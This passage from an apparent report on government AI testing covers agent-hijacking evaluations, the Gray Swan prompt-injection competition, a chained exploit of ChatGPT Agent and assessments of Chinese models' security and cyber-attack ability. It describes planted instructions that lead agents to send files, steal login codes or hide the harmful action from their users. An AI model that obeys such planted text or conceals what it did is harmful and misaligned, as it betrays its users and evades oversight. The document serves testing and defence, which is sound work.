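A human uplift study tests this directly by comparing people who have an AI model with others who have only existing tools, such as internet search. Suppose 8 of 40 novices complete a safe laboratory exercise using internet search alone, and 14 of another 40 complete it using both search and a model. The success rates are 20% and 35%, an uplift of 15 percentage points. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from about −4 to 34 points, so even a study with 80 people might be too small to show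 whether the model helped.

Human uplift studies are slow and expensive, and the task has to be informative without being dangerous. UK AISI therefore saw them as a way to calibrate cheaper tests. If an uplift study shows that novices begin to benefit from models above a certain benchmark score, an office can watch for later models that reach that score. The link between score and benefit may weaken as models and users change, so someone has to repeat the human study from time to time.

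NIST published its draft guidance on evaluating uplift, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026 and invited comments until 22 February 2027. UK AISI had been running uplift studies for more than two years by then, so NIST should have practical experience to draw on when it writes the final version.

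## Attacking AI agents and getting the weaknesses fixed

Security testers have to search for attacks as well as run them, because an attacker who fails will try something else. Their results therefore depend on how well they search, unlike the results of a benchmark, whose questions stay the same however a model answers them. Government offices have done much of this work on agent hijacking, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads.

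Hijacking is possible because developers build agents so that the model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single input. A user's request and a sentence in a stranger's email both reach it as text. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes this as the latest version of an old computer security problem, in which a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from outside data.

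### How a hijacking test works

A tester needs a user task, a planted instruction, a goal for the attacker, and a way to check whether the agent achieved that goal. To test an email assistant, for example, the tester might fill a simulated mailbox with fifty invented messages and ask the agent to list this week's meetings. Before planting the instruction, the tester runs the user task a few times to make sure the agent can do it. Without this check, an agent that can't open the mailbox would get a perfect security score because it would never read the planted instruction.

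The tester then adds an instruction to one of the messages, in a place where a stranger could write, such as the body of an incoming email. The attacker's goal might be to make the agent send a file of invoices to an outside address. The agent receives the same request as before and reads the mailbox. The test runs in a sandbox with simulated mail, so no invoices are really sent.

Afterwards, a program checks the simulated outbox. If the invoices went to the attacker's address, the hijacking succeeded, even if the agent also gave its user a good list of meetings. The tester should also record whether the agent mentioned the planted instruction, because a warned user can limit the damage.

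An agent might complete only part of the attacker's task. For example, it might find the invoices and write the email but get the address wrong. It has still followed the attacker's instructions, so counting only complete successes would make less capable models look more secure. CAISI's private benchmark, HijackEval, therefore records whether an agent partly or fully completed the task.

### Choosing the attacks fairly

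Testers can compare models more fairly by starting with the same collection of attacks for each model, spending the same amount of time on each, and using the strongest attack they find for each. Using the same attack on every model is simpler but unfair, because an attack developed against model A will probably work better on A than on B, even if B has just as many weaknesses.

The attack that does best in a test usually scores well partly by luck. Suppose a tester tries 31 attacks on a model in 20 scenarios, and every attack has a true success rate of 10%. On average, an attack will succeed in two scenarios. But if the results are independent, there is about a 75% chance that at least one of the 31 will succeed in five or more. A tester who reported only that attack's score would overstate the success rate as at least 25%, two and a half times the true rate.

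The remedy, as with benchmark prompts, is to choose the attack on a development set of scenarios and report its result on a separate test set. All 31 attacks run on the development set, and only the best one runs on the test set. In this example, it would succeed in 2 of 20 new scenarios on average, because its earlier luck doesn't carry over. The test set should contain different user tasks, not just reworded ones, because an attack fitted to the development tasks may still have an advantage on reworded versions of them.

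CAISI followed this procedure in July 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes 31 public attacks, four attacker tasks and three places to plant an instruction (emails, calendar events and documents). For each model and each of the 12 combinations of task and place, the evaluators picked the best attack on a development set and then measured it on a test set.

None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. A developer can train a model to resist attacks that anyone can look up, so CAISI also used software that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. After each new candidate, CAISI recorded the success rate of the best attack found so far, which gives some idea of how much work an attacker would have to do. It repeated the search five times. GLM-5.2 withstood more candidates than other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. This evidence is narrower,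 though, because the search covered only one malicious task and one place to plant the attack.

### How new attacks raised success from 11% to 81%

CAISI's early 2025 experiment shows how misleading a test with old attacks can be. The centre tested agents running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. It used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich researchers that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. Claude was among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks, and the strongest attack succeeded only 11% of the time.

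CAISI then held a red-teaming exercise with UK AISI. The testers developed new attacks against this model on a random sample of the workspace's user tasks, then tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack hijacked the agent 81% of the time. The model was the same in both measurements, so an agency that relied on the earlier one would have wrongly thought the agent was fairly safe.

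The testers built the new attacks for the workspace setting, but the attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings. A real attacker may therefore not need to know much about the particular agent they target.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, and Anthropic has released several generations of models since, so the 81% rate can't be used to judge the agents on sale today. The jump from 11% is still a good reason to distrust any low rate that comes only from published attacks.

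The centre's staff also spent several days improving AgentDojo. They fixed faulty scenarios, connected the framework to Inspect, and added three kinds of harm it had not covered: running an untrusted program on the user's computer, copying data in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails. They often got the agent to do each of these. CAISI published the improved version and has since included hijacking tests in its comparisons between American and Chinese models.

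### The Gray Swan competition

A public competition can try many more attacks than a few government experts can. In late 2025 the AI security company Gray Swan held a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. UK AISI and several AI developers sponsored it, and CAISI advised on the scoring and scenarios and helped with the analysis. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded. Every model was hijacked at least once.

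The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. A participant controlled one piece of outside material, such as a message or a web page, and could see the conversation leading up to it. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent carry out a particular harmful action, which a program checked, and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user, which another AI model judged.

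Participants succeeded in 8.5% of their attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of those against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. More capable models were not reliably more secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a benchmark of difficult science questions, but participants succeeded against Kimi K2 only 4.8% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that the model's family and training mattered more than its general ability. Tool-using agents were the easiest to hijack, with 4.8% of attempts succeeding, and coding agents were the hardest, with 2.5%.

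Anthropic had proposed the competition, and its own models performed best. Bias is less of a concern because Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers.

The published 0.5% success rate for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 counts every attempt, including beginners' failed experiments. By the end, participants had found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios used for the main results, or 35%. An attack also generally counted as a failure if the agent revealed it to the user. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply met the concealment rules only 24% of the time, so it must have taken the action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times the published rate.

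Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off any separate filters, so the competition tested models rather than complete products. Most models ran without the extended reasoning that many of them use in practice. The results are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often attacks on a company's email assistant will succeed.

#### Whether attacks transfer between models

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5.

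One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from the same participant, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit weaknesses that models share in how they follow instructions. An agency that runs two agents on models from different companies therefore can't assume that an attack that works on one will fail on the other.

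#### How much depends on the attacker

Dziemian and colleagues described their attack success rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to attacks of this kind, because participants knew more about their targets than most real attackers would. That description is too optimistic, because a more skilled attacker could succeed more often. OpenAI later ran GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models, on a replica of the competition with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

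Changing the attacks can even reverse a ranking, so a buyer who sees only one set of results could easily choose the wrong model. OpenAI sells three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. In the company's own tests of attacks hidden in content, Luna did best, with an average attack success rate of 2.94%, against 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). But *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives figures for attackers with up to 15 attempts, and in those Luna did worst, at 43.9%, with Terra at 30.4% and Sol at 20.0%.

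### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

An attacker who can send one email can usually send 25. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts is 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72% (the pass@k formula).

As with benchmark tasks, the formula overestimates the success rate of repeated attempts if the attack works much better in some scenarios than in others. In an extreme case, an attack with an average success rate of 5% might always work in one scenario out of 20 and never in the rest, so repeating it 25 times would leave the success rate at 5%.

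Published results lie between these extremes. CAISI repeated five attack tasks 25 times each against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results for Claude Opus 4.5 from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. The last column below shows the results expected if all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If independent |
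|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 57% | 80% in 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Schneier) | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |

The formula overestimated the danger every time. For Opus 4.5, the error was small at ten attempts but large at a hundred, probably because early attempts had succeeded in the easy scenarios and only the difficult ones remained.

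Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that a test may not capture. An attacker will do better than the formula predicts if they learn from each failure, and worse if their failures set off an alarm, because the developer may close the account after the third attempt.

The expected number of successes is easier to calculate, because the attempts don't have to be independent. If attackers send an organisation's agents 1,000 planted messages and each has a 0.5% chance of working, five will succeed on average. Those five might be spread across the organisation or all hit the same badly configured agent.

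### Two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer and websites for its user. Most public information about the test comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published that September. NIST confirmed the collaboration two weeks later in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), but referred readers to OpenAI for the details. CAISI and UK AISI also tested Anthropic's safeguards together, and that work led to security improvements as well.

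OpenAI gave CAISI early access to the agent, which helped CAISI's team understand how the system fitted together. The team, which included specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents, then attacked the released product and found two new traditional vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in the software around the model.

CAISI at first thought these flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections in the product blocked their use. It later found that it could get past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking. The full attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

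A team that tested only the model would probably have missed the software flaws, and software specialists without AI expertise might have found but dismissed them. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent to help look for the vulnerabilities, so the product's own abilities made it easier to attack.

CAISI reported the attack to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. That speed suggests the two teams already knew whom to contact. OpenAI did not say how many attempts the 50% success rate was based on, or whether CAISI had tested the fix.

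### From a finding to a fix

UK AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. The institute looked for jailbreaks that would defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute attacked them again. This work and the ChatGPT Agent case suggest that other offices could reproduce a finding, rate its severity, tell the developer privately, test the repair, and then publish what is safe to disclose.

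Testers need to reproduce an attack because a single success may be a fluke. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, many failed. If an attack works in 10 of 20 further attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 27% to 73%, which is wide but leaves no doubt that the problem is real. The tester should also save the logs, settings and product version, because the product may change before the developer reads the report.

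An attack's severity depends on how often it works, how much damage it does, and what the attacker needs to carry it out. The five tasks CAISI repeated ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing and deleting files and demanding a ransom, so their average success rate of 57% was not very informative. Running a malicious program worked often and could have enabled many other attacks. Stealing data in bulk worked less often, but it would do enough harm that developers should still prevent it.

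The rating should account for any help the tester had. UK AISI, for example, could see the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that AISI's evaluations benefited from this kind of access. Such access lets testers find weaknesses faster, but some of their attacks would be much harder for an outsider to develop. Severity can also rise, as it did when CAISI found a way to exploit two apparently harmless flaws.

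The tester then tells the developer privately, because a public warning before the repair would show attackers where to look. Regular contact helps. OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week, and the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to changes in the software, some to better enforcement of OpenAI's rules, and some to further training of the models that detect harmful content. Since neither government can order a developer to fix a weakness, testers should agree in advance on a date when they will warn users if it hasn't been fixed.

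When an attack also works on other developers' models, telling one developer may not be enough. After the Gray Swan competition, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, while CAISI and UK AISI received every attack. A developer therefore did not automatically learn about attacks on a competitor's more robust model, although those were the most likely to work on its own models too. The two governments are in a good position to warn it, but they would have to do so carefully, since every additional person who has a working attack could leak it.

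Private disclosure is also less effective for open-weight models, because the developer can improve the next version but can't repair the copies people have already downloaded. A testing office may then need to advise users to limit what their agents can do.

After a repair, testers should run the original attack again, then try variations on it and new attacks. They should also check that the agent can still do ordinary tasks, because a developer could stop a hijacking attack by making the agent ignore much of its user's email. In the work on biological safeguards, UK AISI concluded that the protections had become substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of requests would have needed sophisticated techniques and would have set off many alarms, probably leading to a ban.

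An office can usually publish the type of attack, the testing method and the success rate without publishing the attack itself. Gray Swan released the software for its competition without the attack texts, but it did publish 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. These are useful for researchers, but publishing them exposed Qwen's users to some risk. Qwen was already easy to hijack, but that only partly excuses the added risk.

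Offices could also publish how many of the vulnerabilities they found developers have fixed, and how long the fixes took. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. A count of the fixes would show how much the public had benefited from this work.

### Whether fixing known attacks makes an agent secure

Fixing weaknesses has a limit, because an attacker whose method stops working can find another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor did, but new attacks developed by the testers still succeeded 81% of the time. In June 2026, almost a year after the ChatGPT Agent repair, the security company Zenity reported a different flaw in an OpenAI agent product, which could let an outsider give instructions to an agent by email. Kevin Townsend wrote in SecurityWeek that OpenAI accepted the finding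 within a day and fixed the flaw within three days, somewhat slower than the 2025 repair.

Schneier, a security expert, thinks that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The figures he published support both points. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.9% of the time against Sonnet 5, another of its recent models. OpenAI had made hardly any progress between GPT-5.5, where attackers succeeded 20.8% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, where they succeeded 20.0% of the time.

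As the objection says, a list of repaired attacks does not prove that a system is secure, but the repairs can help. Closing a software flaw can block every attack that relies on it, however the attacker words the hidden instruction. Training a model to resist one kind of instruction gives less protection, but it can force attackers to spend more time and make more attempts, which gives the developer more chances to notice them.

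Testing also has to continue after a repair, because attacks and products change. Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times in 2026, with new scenarios and newer models. It is also running a three-week public contest that pays people to hijack working agent products, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. This contest should provide better evidence about real risks than the first competition did, since customers use the whole product, not just the model.

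Dziemian and colleagues recommend that developers also limit what an agent can do and keep outside material from controlling its actions. This protects the user even when an attack fools the model. If the email assistant needs a person's approval to send anything to a new address, a planted instruction alone can't make it send the invoices to a stranger. But requiring approval for new addresses would not stop every attack. In one of the competition's scenarios, the attacker's goal was to have the agent mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which doesn't require sending anything.

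## Evaluating foreign models

A government can test a foreign model without the developer's help if the developer has published the weights or sells access to the public. It usually has little other evidence about the safety of Chinese models. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

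CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025 and four more by the end of July 2026, the last jointly with UK AISI. The first found DeepSeek's models easy to hijack and more expensive than a similar American model. The later evaluations found cheaper models and one that resisted hijacking fairly well, but all of these models still trailed the best American ones.

### The procedure

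The office first obtains the model. This is simple for an open-weight model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. The office can use a closed foreign model only through the developer's interface. It should assume that the developer can read every question, and should therefore keep secret material and private benchmarks out of the test.

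Next, staff check that their copy works properly. Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights, and Z.ai seems to serve GLM-5.2 to its users in compressed form, so CAISI tested that version. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to rule out a mistake in its set-up. It also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics; scores were 5–10% lower without it.

Which domestic models the office should use for comparison depends on the question. To find out which country is ahead, it needs the strongest domestic model. A hospital that must keep its data on its own computers needs a comparison with a domestic open-weight model, and a fair cost comparison needs a domestic model similar in ability to the foreign one. The office should choose all the comparison models before it sees any results.

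It then tests capability, security and censorship, and collects adoption figures, which indicate how many people any problem might affect. It should report the four separately, because a single grade would hide what a buyer needs to know. A cheap, capable model that is easy to hijack may be fine for summarising published crop statistics, but it is unsafe to connect to a minister's mailbox.

### Downloaded copies and hosted services

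A downloaded model and the developer's hosted service can give different answers under the same name. The service may add filters, hidden instructions or web search, and the developer can change these at any time, while a downloaded copy stays the same until its owner changes it. CAISI warned that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results from its tests of the weights, especially on security and safeguards.

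Comparing the hosted and downloaded versions of a model also helps an evaluator find the cause of a problem. If a hosted chatbot refuses to discuss a banned political movement, the cause could be the model or a filter around it. If the downloaded model refuses too, the developer probably trained it to. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, drew this conclusion about the political bias that CAISI found in DeepSeek's weights.

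The data risks also depend on whether a model is hosted or downloaded. Anyone who types a patient's history into a hosted service sends it to the company that runs the service. In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the US House Select Committee on the CCP alleged that DeepSeek's app sends data to China. By early 2025, Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had blocked the app on government devices, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. A hospital that runs the downloaded weights on its own computers sends the developer nothing, so the main argument for banning the app doesn't apply.

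The hospital still faces some risks. A hijacked agent can send the same patient's history to a criminal from a computer in the hospital's basement. The usual tests would probably also miss a backdoor, because evaluators would have to guess the input that triggers it.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and three closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

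The table gives the main findings as CAISI summarised them, and they don't all describe the same DeepSeek model. CAISI's summary doesn't name the cheaper American model, so the table takes the name, GPT-5-mini, from Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

| Subject | DeepSeek model | American comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | V3.1 | Best US model | US model ahead on almost every benchmark |
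| Cost | V3.1 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini 35% cheaper on average, over 13 benchmarks |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 | US frontier models | DeepSeek agents 12 times likelier to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaks | R1-0528 | US reference models | Answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% |
| Political narratives | DeepSeek models | US reference models | Four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives |

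The figure of 12 times was for R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model. A company that chose V3.1 because it was DeepSeek's most capable model would therefore have got an agent that was even easier to hijack.

That figure is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often the attacks worked. Ticong gives rates for one kind of attack. "DeepSeek R1", which could mean either version of R1, tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models, a ratio of about nine. Other hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware, all in a simulated environment.

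For jailbreaks, Ticong gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for US models. CAISI's 94% is just below the DeepSeek range, so Ticong was probably describing different tests. Either way, a common jailbreak got past R1-0528's safeguards almost every time.

MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more. CAISI had found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less, so a job that costs $100 with DeepSeek would cost $65 with GPT-5-mini, which makes DeepSeek about 54% more expensive. MeriTalk also wrote that DeepSeek trailed by 20% in solving tasks, but CAISI's figure was "over 20%" and applied only to software engineering and cyber tasks, where the gap was largest.

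"Four times" makes the political finding sound larger than it is. According to Ticong, V3.1 agreed with misleading party narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. Its rate was therefore around four times theirs in Chinese and twice theirs in English.

CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, to almost eleven times the earlier number. Downloads are a rough measure of adoption, since a student's download counts as much as a bank's. Ticong adds that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, about 25% more than the American open-weight model received in its first month. OpenRouter is a service that gives software developers access to many models.

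### Criticisms of the DeepSeek report

#### The choice of comparison models

CAISI later republished eight of its capability scores when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The American lead in those scores depended heavily on which American model was used for comparison.

| Benchmark (% correct) | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
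|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
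| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

GPT-5 beat DeepSeek V3.1 on all eight benchmarks. But V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of them and gpt-oss, the only American model in the comparison that anyone could download, on six. A firm that had to host its own model would have learned more from the gpt-oss results than from the GPT-5 results. Comparing each country's best model is still the right way to find out which country leads, and CAISI did publish the other scores.

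MeriTalk pointed out that CAISI left out xAI's Grok, which others had found to generate misinformation and hateful language. Including it might have narrowed the gap on misleading answers. According to MeriTalk, CAISI cautioned that the results were preliminary, that its measurements had known limitations, and that including a model did not imply it was superior.

#### The cost method

CAISI compared DeepSeek V3.1 with a smaller American model of similar performance and acknowledged the limits of this comparison, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The approach is reasonable, because a model with a low price per token isn't cheap to use if it needs three times as many tokens. But the result depends heavily on which American model is chosen.

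The centre explained that choice much better when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This time DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 instead, because the two had similar skill at short cyber tasks. On tasks that both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28, about 45 times less. Both offices' results can be right, but a reader who sees only one will badly misjudge how much an organisation would save by switching. Each office also counted only tasks that both models it compared had solved, which leaves out the cost of tasks a model fails.

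#### Open weights against guarded services

DeepSeek's downloaded models had only their training to protect them from attacks, while GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only as services, to which their developers can add filters. Comparing their jailbreak rates is therefore not a fair way to measure how well each company trains its models. CAISI defended the same practice in its GLM-5.2 assessment. It added no filters to the open-weight models because someone who hosts them wouldn't have any by default, and it tested American models as the public gets them. That reasoning works well for a buyer, but a comparison with the open-weight gpt-oss would have been a fairer test of training alone.

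#### The minister's framing

Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested only one foreign company's models, so its results could not support a claim about foreign AI in general. Its later tests are evidence against that claim, since none of the public attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2. Winsome Marketing argued on its company blog that the Action Plan had settled the conclusion in advance by asking CAISI to look for risks in adversaries' systems, though it accepted that the security weaknesses appeared genuine. But CAISI has published results favourable to Chinese models, including V4 Pro's lower costs, which makes it harder to believe that it simply produces the results political leaders want.

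### Later Chinese models

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It scored 93.1% on one mathematics benchmark, the highest of any model in the comparison, but the benchmark has only 58 problems, so the model's lead over GPT-5 amounts to less than one problem.

The most useful finding was that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers varied by language. It agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An evaluator who tested it only in English would have called it nearly uncensored. These percentages aren't comparable with those in the DeepSeek report, because CAISI had since added questions. They also measure agreement, so a model that censored a subject by refusing to discuss it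 would probably score low. Few people were using Kimi K2 Thinking. A month after its release, it had a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same stage. CAISI reported no hijacking or jailbreak tests for it.

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why a government should run its own capability tests. DeepSeek's figures indicated that it was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's ability scale and the leading GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

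V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 were close on familiar public tests such as GPQA, where they scored 90% and 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. DeepSeek may have picked benchmarks that suited its model, or the public questions may have leaked into its training data. Leaks can't be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also did badly on a public set of hard cyber problems. It may be worse at long tasks. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which would rule out choosing them for this result.

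By July 2026, when CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, the Chinese models had improved in some respects. CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before it. In the hijacking tests, GLM-5.2 resisted attacks better than other open-weight models but less well than the American closed models.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent. It refused most of the 30 plainly malicious cyber requests CAISI gave it, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, apparently because the tasks did not present the exploits as part of a crime. A test made up only of overtly malicious requests would have missed this. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese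 ones. These results describe the model with its refusals intact, but anyone who hosts it can remove them.

### Worked example: Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its cyber abilities on 23 July, so they had a week at most. They ran only a selection of tests because of the model's hosting arrangements, and called the results preliminary.

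One test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks, each based on a real flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a website's code. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

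The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers. An attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table combines the figures in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with the American average on ExploitBench from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
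|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% on average |
| Tasks with full code execution | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 of 10 | Not given | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3's 32% is a share of the available partial credits, and the model didn't write a working attack for any of the flaws. Small differences on this scale are also suspect, because CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the same benchmark two weeks earlier. The offices didn't explain the change.

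#### What the intervals allow

Kimi K3 succeeded in 0 of 41 tasks, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0% to about 9% for its true success rate. It may therefore still be able to achieve full code execution. If its true success rate were 5%, it would fail all 41 tasks about one time in eight, and an attacker with a hundred similar flaws to try could expect five successes. But the interval does rule out a rate near the leading models' average of 49%, since a model that good would almost never fail 41 times in a row. All 41 flaws are in V8, so even this conclusion may not hold for other software, such as a hospital's booking system.

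Kimi K3 completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, so the confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. An attacker might need two or three attempts, or several hundred. The single success proves that Kimi K3 can complete the attack without help, which matters more than the rate.

The number of completed attacks doesn't clearly separate Kimi K3 from the best American models either. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and completed seven attacks between them, the split would be at least as uneven as six to one about 6% of the time. If they completed eight, it would be at least as uneven as seven to one about 2% of the time. The average number of steps completed is better evidence because it counts the progress made in every attempt. It also shows that Kimi K3's successful run was unusual, since its other nine attempts must have stopped at around step 15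 on average.

#### Safeguards and missing defenders

The offices switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block cyberattacks. Kimi K3 ran with its own safeguards, which didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The comparison therefore measures ability, but availability would matter more to a criminal. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi K3 could well be more useful to a criminal than the stronger American models, because nobody can withdraw it or ban its users.

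The simulated network was also an easy target. It had no defenders or security software, agents were not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure there was a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks when someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Even that limited ability is a risk to small firms, many of which have nobody monitoring alarms overnight.

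The offices may have underestimated the model. They limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and UK AISI had said in its own study of open-weight models that it hadn't tried to improve their performance with special prompts or tools.

### How far open-weight models trail

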